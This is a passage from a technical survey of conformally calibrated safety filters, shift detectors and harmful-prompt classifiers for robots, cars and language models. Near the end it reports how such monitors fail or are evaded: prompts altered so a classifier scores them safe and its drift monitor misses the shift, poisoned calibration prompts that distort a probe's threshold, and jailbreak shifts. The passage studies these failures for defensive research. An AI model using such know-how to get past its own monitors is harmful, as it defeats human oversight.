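Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, analyse the cost of such queries. At each step, their method either makes a prediction, and never learns whether it was right, or asks for the correct label. Each label shows how every possible threshold would have done on that step, and the method gradually favours the thresholds that did best. Over $T$ steps it asks for a label on an average fraction $T^{-1/3}$ of them. From their bound, the share of steps with a correct prediction falls short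 of the chosen level by at most

$$\frac{1+2\sqrt{\ln M}}{T^{1/3}}$$

on average, where $M$ is the number of candidate thresholds. With 20 candidates and 1,000 steps, the method asks for a label on 10 per cent of steps and the shortfall can be as large as 0.45. With a million steps, these figures fall to 1 per cent and 0.045. The proof also assumes that the method's choices do not affect the later data, so it does not cover a filter whose interventions change which states the car reaches.

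*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) allows later data to depend on earlier choices. Its method decides whether a language model should answer a question or say that it doesn't know. The method limits the error rate among the answers given, for which Adaptive Conformal Filtering guarantees only $\alpha/f$. The number of errors above the target grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt T$. The excess error rate is this number divided by the number of answers, so a system that answers only 1 per cent of questions could have an excess rate 100 times as large as one that answers all of them.

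The method also gets more information from each piece of feedback. If the system answers a question, the user's reaction shows what would have happened at every threshold that allows the answer, including looser ones. If it declines, this shows only that it would also have declined at every stricter threshold. For a safety filter, accepting an action would likewise show how looser thresholds would have done at that step, but refusing one would not show whether a looser threshold would have been safe.

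## Detecting a shift and handing control to a backup policy

Online adjustment responds to errors one at a time but doesn't test whether the original calibration still applies. A designer can test this by comparing new scores with the calibration scores, then give the backup policy control once the two sets no longer look similar. Feldman and colleagues suggest such a check for their quadcopter alarm.

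### Betting that the ranks have changed

A conformal test martingale turns the comparison into a bet. Each new case gets a p-value based on its rank among the $n$ earlier scores:

$$p = \frac{\#\{i : s_i > s_{\text{new}}\} + u}{n+1}$$

where $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and no two scores are equal. If 9 of 199 earlier scores are higher than the new one, $p$ lies between 0.045 and 0.05. For exchangeable cases every rank is equally likely, so $p$ is uniform between 0 and 1. The new case then joins the earlier ones, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* proves that the successive p-values are independent.

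An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on low p-values, which correspond to high danger scores. Each case multiplies the wealth by $1.5 - p$. This factor averages 1 when $p$ is uniform, so the bet is fair as long as nothing has changed. In the following run, the scores rise from the sixth case on.

| Case | p-value | Factor | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 1.15 | 1.01 |
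| 3 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 1.02 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 1.26 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 0.04 | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| 7 | 0.10 | 1.40 | 1.83 |
| 8 | 0.02 | 1.48 | 2.71 |
| 9 | 0.07 | 1.43 | 3.88 |

The alarm sounds when the wealth reaches $1/\delta$, where $\delta$ is now the tolerated probability of ever raising a false alarm. For $\delta = 0.05$ the limit is 20. If each later case multiplies the wealth by about 1.44, it passes 20 on case 14, the ninth after the shift.

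Ville's inequality justifies the limit. Suppose the gambler stops on reaching 20. Every bet is fair, so the expected wealth stays at 1. If the chance of reaching 20 were above 5 per cent, that outcome alone would raise the expected wealth above 1. The argument works however long the monitoring lasts.

The gambler may use past p-values but not the scores themselves. *Betting on Moments* (2026) points out that under exchangeability, a martingale that uses the full data must stay constant, so it can never raise an alarm. The choice of bet also determines which shifts the gambler can detect. A bet on low or high p-values fails if the scores spread out equally in both directions. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) reports that such bets detected almost none of these shifts, while a bet on the spread of the ranks did detect them.

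Some designers accept a weaker guarantee in return for faster detection. In the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure, a new gambler starts with a wealth of 1 at every step, and the alarm sounds when the gamblers' combined wealth reaches $c$. A false alarm will eventually occur, but the average wait is at least $c$ steps. At ten decisions a second, a $c$ of 20,000 gives an average wait of at least 33 minutes.

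### Dependent scores and long quiet periods

Ville's inequality requires fair bets, which the steps of a single drive do not provide. *The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulates a forecaster that predicts 96 steps ahead and makes a new forecast at every step, so successive scores share 95 of their 96 outcomes. At the 5 per cent level, 58 or 59 of 60 runs raised a false alarm, compared with 2 or 3 of 60 when the outcomes were independent. Using only every 96th score restored the guarantee, provided the model behind the scores was not learning.

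A model that keeps learning can hide a real change in the data. In tests on real data, a forecaster that kept learning adapted to a lasting change within 96 steps, while the errors of the original frozen model stayed high. A designer who retrains the critic should therefore monitor for changes with a frozen copy.

For the car, the safe choice is one score per drive. In the run above, the alarm would come after nine drives in the new conditions. That is quick enough for a fleet operator deciding when to recalibrate, but too slow for a car that has just reached ice.

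Shifts that come late take longer to detect. Each new score joins the pool with which later cases are compared, so after a shift the new cases make one another look normal. Comparing every case with a fixed reference set avoids this, but a finite set never matches the true distribution exactly, and bets could profit from the mismatch without any shift. The detector therefore applies a penalty to each bet. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, show that these penalties deplete the detector's wealth while there is no shift. In one simulation, an existing detector of this kind needed a median of 24 cases to detect an immediate shift, but 216 if the shift came after 4,000 normal cases.

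Liu and colleagues divide one unit of wealth among gamblers who start betting at different times and hold their shares as cash until then, so the gambler who starts just after the shift has lost nothing. After 4,000 normal cases, this method detected 90 per cent of shifts within 72 cases, while the existing detector needed 245. The delay still grows with the logarithm of the time before the shift, and they prove that no detector with a fixed limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm can avoid this.

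### Ignoring the shifts that weights can correct

An ordinary martingale also raises an alarm for harmless changes, such as a move to easier roads. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) weights the ranks by the likelihood ratios used in weighted conformal prediction. If the weights are right and the chance of each outcome given the input has not changed, the weighted p-values are again uniform, and the martingale's wealth stays low.

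WATCH runs two martingales. The first monitors only the inputs. When it detects a change, WATCH starts training a classifier to distinguish new inputs from old ones, and the second martingale uses the resulting weights. An alarm from the second martingale means that reweighting has failed. If the inputs have also changed, the likely cause is a covariate shift too large to correct. If the inputs have not changed, the outcomes probably have, as when a road turns icy and the critic has no input for grip.

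Prinster and colleagues tested the adaptation on a survey of medical spending, with a harmless shift after the 500th of 3,000 test cases. The ordinary martingale raised an alarm even though the prediction intervals covered more outcomes after the shift. The weighted martingale raised no alarm, and the reweighted intervals became narrower while still meeting their target. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the weighted martingale raised no alarm for mild and moderate changes in brightness but did at the strongest level, when only 30 per cent of the images were unaltered.

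They also measured how many cases it took to detect a harmful change in the outcomes. The comparison method, by Podkopaev and Ramdas, tracks the error rate of the prediction intervals directly. The table gives averages over 200 runs for two settings: a 1 per cent chance of ever raising a false alarm, and an average of 20,000 cases before a false alarm.

| Dataset | WATCH, 1% | Error tracking, 1% | WATCH, 20,000 cases | Error tracking, 20,000 cases |
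|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH detected shifts more than three times as fast under the strict guarantee. Under the weaker guarantee its advantage was smaller, and for bicycle hire it had none. Ordinary martingales were about as fast as weighted ones, so the benefit of weighting is fewer needless alarms.

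Each of these cases came with its true outcome, but a safety filter does not get the outcomes of the actions it refuses. Labelled hazards are also rare. If detecting a change took 116 hazards, and 2 per cent of proposals were hazards, the car would make 5,800 proposals before the alarm sounded.

In a corrected version of the paper, the theorem also assumes that each new case may depend on which cases came before it, but not on their order. Independent cases meet this condition, but the steps of a drive do not, because the car's next position depends on its current one.

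### Switching between a fast and a cautious policy

A robot that has to react within seconds needs a signal at every step. Huang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts*, use the recent errors of a prediction to choose between two policies. In a simulated highway with four lanes and 50 other cars, a network predicted how close the nearest car would be three steps later, on a scale where 1 means contact. Quantile tracking, the online update that moves a threshold directly, kept an estimate $q$ of the 90 per cent quantile of the prediction error. The cautious policy drove whenever

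$$\text{predicted closeness} + q \ge q_{\text{safe}}$$

The car became cautious if a collision seemed near or if its recent predictions had been poor. All training took place at 20 to 30 metres per second, and higher speeds were allowed afterwards. Each drive ended at a collision or after 40 seconds, and the table gives average durations.

| Policy | Up to 30 m/s | Up to 40 m/s | Up to 50 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
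| Fast policy alone | 33.6 s | 19.4 s | 13.3 s |
| Learned policy with $q$ as an input | 32.2 s | 25.0 s | 20.1 s |
| Switching rule | 38.7 s | 37.8 s | 34.9 s |

In the last column, the average speed was 25 metres per second with the switching rule and 36 with the fast policy, so part of the gain came from driving slowly. But in a separate test at speeds up to 40 metres per second, the rule was faster than five alternatives, including the same rule without $q$, at the same collision frequency. The learned policy made poor use of $q$, probably because large values were very rare in its training.

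The guarantee covers prediction errors, not collisions. It assumes that the policy is "eventually safe", which here means that if $q$ stays above some level for $K$ steps, the share of errors over those steps falls below the target. Huang and colleagues say that the switching rule meets this assumption by design, but that is true only if the cautious policy makes the surroundings more predictable. In their highway tests, the cautious policy could not drive slower than 20 metres per second, and some drives still ended in collisions.

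They also tested the rule on a four-legged robot that estimates its position with a camera and can lose track of it when walking fast. The robot slowed down when the sum of $q$ and the predicted risk of a tracking error was high. It walked three closed paths three times each. It generally finished closer to its starting point than when it used the prediction alone, and usually took slightly longer. Slowing down is an unusually dependable backup because it removes the cause of the errors.

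### Treating the unfamiliar as a failure

In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) train the backup policy to avoid situations poorly covered by the world model's training data. Their method, UNISafe, trains several networks to predict the next code from the current code and action. The uncertainty $u$ is the entropy of their combined prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. This subtraction removes the noise that all the networks predict and leaves their disagreement.

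To set a limit $\epsilon$ on the uncertainty, they take recorded trajectories that played no part in training and note a high quantile of $u$ in each. The conformal quantile of these values is $\epsilon$. The safety margin then becomes

$$\min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon - u)\}$$

where $\ell(z)$ is the learned margin to known failures and $\kappa$ is a positive scaling factor. The margin is negative in a known failure and also wherever the uncertainty exceeds $\epsilon$. Training a Hamilton-Jacobi value on it gives a critic and a backup policy that avoid both.

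Like the guarantee for the surgical failure detector calibrated on successful runs, this one covers false alarms but not failures to detect unfamiliar conditions. It ensures that, with a chosen probability, a new trajectory from familiar conditions has at most a small share of its steps above the limit.

In a simulated car task, the training data contained no failures. The resulting critic still correctly classified 93 per cent of safe states and 95 per cent of unsafe ones. Raising the limit by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe states classified correctly to 43 per cent. In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table gives the results of 1,000 attempts per filter.

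| Filter | Success | Failure | Neither | Actions filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, with expected noise counted as uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe succeeded most often, but still failed in one attempt out of five. Seo and colleagues also replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had toppled a real Jenga tower, and fewer toppled it with UNISafe than with the filter for known failures. They state that the method assumes a familiar starting state and no unknown disturbances.

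### World models that are wrong without disagreement

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) tested UNISafe on a simulated car that entered a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. UNISafe's networks had learned from the same data and made the same mistake, so their predictions stayed similar and the uncertainty stayed below its limit until the car crashed. Adaptive Conformal Filtering also failed. Its error signal stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone, because the critic's scores still matched targets computed by the same critic.

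The paper's own method measures the gap between the predicted code and the code inferred from the next camera image. Adaptive conformal inference turns the recent gaps into a radius, and the filter uses the lowest safety value within that radius of the next prediction. A limit calibrated on whole trajectories keeps the radius from growing too large. In the slippery zone, the gap rose sharply, and the backup policy steered the car away in time.

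On a simulated arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase, Cao and Bansal's method had the fewest failures under normal conditions. When they changed the world model's time step or delayed its images, UNISafe had the fewest failures but often stalled. It treated unfamiliar states as unsafe, and its backup policy kept driving the arm into states it could not recover from. Their method had the highest success rate in these conditions.

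The researchers replayed recorded movements on a real arm carrying a tomato in a dustpan, with images ten steps out of date. Their filter rescued twice as many of the failing runs as the best competing filter. UNISafe did well when the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, a movement its networks flagged as unfamiliar.

The paper's theorem bounds how often the gap exceeds the radius. With the settings of the simulated arm, the bound is 47 per cent of 100 steps, at 95 per cent confidence, which is too loose to explain the good results. The theorem also assumes that new trajectories resemble the calibration ones, and the paper acknowledges that this assumption fails if the calibration data contain no recovery actions. The gap can reveal only what the encoder represents, so it can't warn of an obstacle that the encoder omits, as the plain world model's encoder does in the ball maze.

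### Whether the backup still works

Suppose a car needs four metres to swerve clear on a dry road and eight on a wet one. If a monitor detects rain when the car is six metres from an obstacle, the backup policy takes over but the car still hits the obstacle. The monitor detected the rain correctly, but the threshold and the hazard labels were based on a backup that needed only four metres.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* makes this dependence explicit. Call a state recoverable if the backup policy can bring the system from there to a safe stop. If the system is deterministic and the backup depends only on the state, applying the backup in a recoverable state always leads to another recoverable state. The only way to leave the recoverable states is then to accept a hazard, so the bound on the miss rate also limits the chance of leaving them in one step.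 If the backup can fail, refusals add a risk of their own:

$$P(\text{leaving}) \le P(\text{hazard accepted}) + P(\text{refusal})\,r$$

where $r$ is the chance that the backup fails after a refusal. Suppose a filter refuses 300 of 1,000 proposals and accepts two hazards. If the backup fails after 10 per cent of refusals in the new conditions, refusals lead to 30 failures, fifteen times as many as the accepted hazards. A stricter threshold makes this worse, and some of Tabbara and colleagues' critics did worse when they switched earlier.

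The backup policies of UNISafe and of Cao and Bansal learn inside the same world model as the critic, so an error in that model can cause errors in both the critic and the backup policy. Searching for the lowest nearby safety value triggers the handover earlier, but it does not correct the backup policy's actions afterwards.

*Policy Library CBF* (2026) proposes checking several candidate policies by simulating each one forward, because a single backup may become unsuitable when conditions change while another policy would still be safe. But the simulation has to reflect the new conditions, and a detected shift is a reason to doubt that it does.

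*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) describes a backup that does not depend on the component that may fail. In simulation, an aircraft steers along a taxiway using a learned perception system, but the controller always has a fallback plan that does not use that system. A conformally calibrated monitor detects when perception errors exceed what the controller can tolerate. Certifying the system in a new setting took orders of magnitude fewer samples than retraining the perception network would have. The fallback plan protects the aircraft if perception fails, but it could still fail on a slippery taxiway if it was computed for normal grip.

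## Calibrated safety critics for language model outputs

A filter for a language model can work without a separate backup policy, because the model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and can draw another token if the filter rejects one. The state is the prompt plus the answer so far, the action is the next token, and a violation is a finished answer that a judge labels unsafe. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) built and calibrated such a filter in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*.

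### Filtering tokens by their value

The value $V_t$ is the probability that the finished answer will be safe if the unfiltered model writes the rest of it. Value-filtered decoding refuses every token whose value is below a threshold $c$ and keeps the relative probabilities of the others:

$$\pi_c(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\,\mathbf{1}\{V_t \ge c\}}{Z_c}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far, $\pi$ is the unfiltered model and $Z_c$ is the total probability of the permitted tokens. Suppose the unfiltered model begins its answer with "Sure" (value 0.1) 60 per cent of the time, "Sorry" (value 0.95) 30 per cent and "Well" (value 0.5) 10 per cent. With $c = 0.2$, the filter blocks "Sure", so the model begins with "Sorry" 75 per cent of the time and "Well" 25 per cent.

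Einbinder and colleagues prove that filtering with the true value cannot lower the expected safety of an answer. The value before a token is the average of the values after it, here 0.395. Removing the tokens below the threshold raises the average, here to 0.84. They extend the result to the whole answer by repeating this argument from the last token back to the first.

A filter that used the true value would do much better than the theorem guarantees. A finished answer has a value of either 1 or 0, so any threshold above zero would rule out every unsafe answer, provided at least one first token passes. The unsafe answers that get through in practice therefore come mainly from errors in the learned value.

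The second theorem limits unnecessary interventions, in which the filter refuses a token in an answer that would have been safe. If a share $p$ of the unfiltered model's answers are safe, the bound on the share of safe answers affected simplifies to

$$\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}$$

The paper's proof uses Ville's inequality, but simple counting gives the same result. Suppose 160 of 1,000 answers are unsafe and $c$ is 0.2. When an answer's value first falls below 0.2, its chance of ending safely is less than 20 per cent, so at least 80 per cent of such answers end up unsafe. Since only 160 answers are unsafe, the value can fall below 0.2 in at most 200 answers. At most 40 of those are safe, which is 4.8 per cent of the 840 safe answers.

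### Replacing the true value with a learned one

Both proofs assume that the critic gives the true value. The first requires each value to be the exact average of the values that can follow, and the last value to match the judge's label. If a critic overrates a dangerous continuation, filtering can make that continuation more likely. The second proof requires that the fraction of answers that end safely, among those with a value below $c$, is less than $c$, which is false if the critic is too pessimistic.

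The learned critic is a small network that takes the language model's internal activations as input. For each dataset, Einbinder and colleagues trained it on 5,000 prompts with 16 or 24 sampled answers each. Another language model, Llama 3.1 8B, labelled the answers, and its labels matched the researchers' on 91.4 per cent of a sample of 280. The critic ranked answers well, with a ROC-AUC of 0.94 to 0.96. But its expected calibration error was 0.13 to 0.20, so a score of 0.2 can't be read as a 20 per cent chance that an answer is safe.

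They restore the bound on unnecessary interventions with conformal risk control, which here reduces to the rank argument. They take held-out answers from the unfiltered model, keep only the safe ones, and record the critic's lowest value in each. On one dataset, about 860 of 1,000 held-out answers were safe, so a 5 per cent target sets the threshold at the 43rd-lowest of these minima. A new safe answer then has at most a 5 per cent chance of falling below the threshold at one or more tokens, however inaccurate the critic is.

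Like the surgical failure detector calibrated on successful runs, this filter has no guaranteed limit on its miss rate. The roughly 140 unsafe answers that the calibration discards could provide one. If the threshold were set to the seventh-highest of their minima, the filter would intervene in a new unsafe answer with at least 95 per cent probability. But an intervention only replaces a token, so the resulting answer may still be unsafe.

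*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) calibrates classifiers that flag suspicious emails in the same way, on legitimate cases. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the classifier, calibration cut the share of legitimate emails flagged from 4.0 to 0.8 per cent, but also the share of harmful emails detected from 93.8 to 87.5 per cent. The language models returned only 10 or 11 different scores, which left few thresholds to choose from. Correcting the scores with temperature scaling or isotonic regression did not change the decisions.

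### How much safer the answers became

Einbinder and colleagues tested their filter on three small open models (Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 E4B) and three datasets of prompts, many of which are requests for help with something harmful. The filter first draws one token. If it rejects that token, it draws 39 more and uses the first that passes, or the one with the highest value if none does. The table shows results for two of the datasets. The safety figures have standard errors of 1 to 3 percentage points.

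| Target rate of unnecessary interventions | HH-RLHF: safe answers | HH-RLHF: answers unchanged | BeaverTails: safe answers | BeaverTails: answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 84% | 100% | 86% | 100% |
| 5% | 83.0% | 83.2% | 86.5% | 85.2% |
| 25% | 89.5% | 63.6% | 85.5% | 69.2% |
| 45% | 93.5% | 44.2% | 90.0% | 48.2% |
| 65% | 96.0% | 31.4% | 92.5% | 31.0% |
| 85% | 96.0% | 12.8% | 95.0% | 15.0% |

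The measured rate of unnecessary interventions stayed close to its target, but a target of 5 per cent did not visibly improve safety. On HH-RLHF, the filter changed about 17 per cent of all answers. At most about 4 of those 17 percentage points were safe answers, so the other 13 were answers that would have been unsafe without the filter. The filter therefore changed about four-fifths of all unsafe answers, but most of them evidently stayed unsafe, probably because the threshold is so low at this setting that a replacement token can pass and still lead to an unsafe answer.

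The filter also made some safe answers unsafe. In one published example, the unfiltered model declined to explain how to make drug paraphernalia, but the filtered model expressed disapproval and then began to explain it.

The comparison methods used the same critic. Controlled decoding multiplies each token's probability by $e^{\lambda V_t}$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the adjustment. ARGS adds a multiple of the value to the probability and picks the token with the highest total. CARDS accepts tokens with a probability that increases with their value. All three changed every answer. Value-filtered decoding stayed closer to the unfiltered model at similar levels of safety, but on the third dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, it was no better at combining safety with helpfulness.

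The Llama model that labelled the critic's training data also judged the final answers. If it wrongly labels some kind of answer as safe, the critic learns the same mistake and the results don't show it.

### New prompts and the filter's own effect

The guarantee holds even though the filter affects later tokens, which is unusual for a safety filter. Until the filter first refuses a token, the answer is exactly what the unfiltered model would have written. The guarantee covers only whether the filter refuses a token in an answer that would have been safe, so answers from the unfiltered model are the right calibration data. Those answers do not depend on the threshold, so the calibration is not circular.

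The guarantee no longer applies after the first refusal. The critic was trained on the unfiltered model's answers, but it must now evaluate text that this model might rarely produce. The safety of the final answer depends on the critic's errors on such text, and nothing bounds those errors. Conformal policy control, by contrast, limits the rate of violations under the new policy.

The bound also does not cover new kinds of prompt. Suppose the calibration prompts are everyday questions and chemistry students then start using the model. Safe answers to their questions may mention dangerous substances, and the critic may give these answers low values. The filter could then intervene in far more than 5 per cent of safe answers. A larger share of unsafe answers would not by itself break the bound, which concerns only safe answers.

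Einbinder and colleagues tested the filter after adding random errors to the critic. When the noise had twice the standard deviation of the learned value, the share of safe answers stayed at about 94 per cent on HH-RLHF but fell from 93.5 to 87.5 per cent on PKU-SafeRLHF. A new kind of prompt may be harder to handle, because it can shift the critic's scores in one direction throughout an answer.

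### Updating the language model

Updating the language model breaks the calibration guarantee because the new model writes different answers and may also represent the same text with different activations. A critic trained on the old model's activations would then receive unfamiliar input.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, froze probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations, and then updated the two language models they read. Storing the models' weights at lower precision reduced the probes' AUC by 0.05 or more in only 1 to 3 per cent of cases, but further training with small added weight matrices did so in 43 to 54 per cent. Probes for private information were the most fragile. Duan then used unlabelled prompts to fit a map between the new and old activations, which repaired all 111 cases that needed it.

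AUC measures only ranking, so it can stay the same while every score moves across the threshold. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set the threshold to flag 1 per cent of harmless prompts, then froze it along with the probe. In 10 of 18 comparisons the false alarm rate at least doubled after the backbone update, and in one it fell by at least half. In the worst case it rose from 1.01 to 15.12 per cent. Yet AUC never moved by more than 0.0058, and a check based on Duan's criteria flagged none of the 18 comparisons.

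Mapping the activations back often left the false alarm rate far from its target. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts worked better in the nine comparisons of the first phase. It brought the average false alarm rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target without any new labels. But the stored prompts need protection from tampering, because when Shire and Kim replaced 1 per cent of them with harmful prompts chosen to distort the threshold, the probe flagged at most 1.7 per cent of harmful prompts.

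Recalibrating value-filtered decoding takes one more step, because its calibration set contains answers as well as prompts. The updated model must answer the stored prompts again, and the judge must pick out the safe answers. This restores the bound for prompts of the same kind, and is much easier than collecting new crash data with a car. Recalibration does not restore the critic's ability to recognise unsafe answers, so the critic may also need retraining.

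Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) report a more severe failure in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*. A toxicity classifier's AUC fell from 85 to 50 per cent, no better than chance, while its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. However, they added artificial noise instead of updating a model. They describe noise of size 0.02 as a rotation of about 1 degree, but their formula for Gaussian noise gives about 31 degrees in 896 dimensions. The experiment shows that high confidence doesn't guarantee accuracy, but it provides little evidence of how much damage an ordinary update does.

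### Monitoring a deployed classifier

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested whether a monitor could detect a shift from the scores alone and whether reweighting could then repair the calibration. The study covered four classifiers of harmful prompts and five kinds of shift, such as rephrased requests, mixed languages and published jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones. The monitor measured the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between the first 100 or 200 scores and the latest 100 or 200, and raised an alarm when the distance exceeded a limit set on 50 streams without a shift.

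The monitor passed 694 of 800 tests, or 86.8 per cent. To pass, it had to raise its first alarm after the shift and raise none on a matching stream without a shift. It eventually raised an alarm in all 800 shifted streams, so the failures were all false alarms. With the shorter window, the average delay was 39.7 prompts. Llama Guard 3 took an average of 94 prompts to react to mixed languages, while a fine-tuned DeBERTa classifier took 24 to react to published jailbreaks.

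These figures do not show that the monitor can detect a failing classifier, because the shifted prompts were mostly harmful and the earlier ones harmless, so a perfect classifier would also have triggered the alarm. When the new prompts were altered to make DeBERTa score them as safe, the monitor on DeBERTa's scores missed the shift in 38 of 40 runs because the classifier's errors made the scores look normal.

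Drawing harmless prompts from several sources, including creative writing and computer code, raised the false alarm rate from 4.3 to 23.4 per cent. Resetting the threshold using representative traffic lowered it to 2.6 per cent.

After an alarm, Leong's system estimates weights by training a second classifier to tell new prompts from old, then recalculates the conformal threshold. The target was 90 per cent coverage, meaning that the system's set of possible labels should contain the true label for 90 per cent of prompts. The table shows coverage after two of the shifts.

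| Classifier | Jailbreaks, no weights | Jailbreaks, weights | Rephrased requests, no weights | Rephrased requests, weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 82.5% | 98.5% | 39.5% | 78.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 79.0% | 81.0% | 36.5% | 37.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 54.0% | 56.0% | 17.5% | 19.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 69.0% | 76.5% | 19.0% | 19.5% |

Reweighting helped DeBERTa but did almost nothing for the other three. Their internal representations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so with only a few hundred examples the second classifier could separate old prompts from new ones perfectly. As a result, every old prompt received the lowest permitted weight, 0.1. Because the weights were equal, the effective sample size was 300 out of 300, and the usual warning sign of failed reweighting, a low effective sample size, did not appear.

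Compressing the representations to 32 dimensions prevented the weights from collapsing. On published jailbreaks, coverage rose from 55.5 to 88.5 per cent for Llama Guard 3 and from 69.0 to 89.5 per cent for ShieldGemma. With 128 dimensions, the weights collapsed again for both classifiers. Leong did not measure the gain in coverage for the other shifts and describes the method as a heuristic without a guarantee. The calibration prompts were all harmless and the new ones all counted as harmful, so this was not a pure covariate shift. Reweighting the harmless prompts provides no evidence of how the classifier scores harmful ones.
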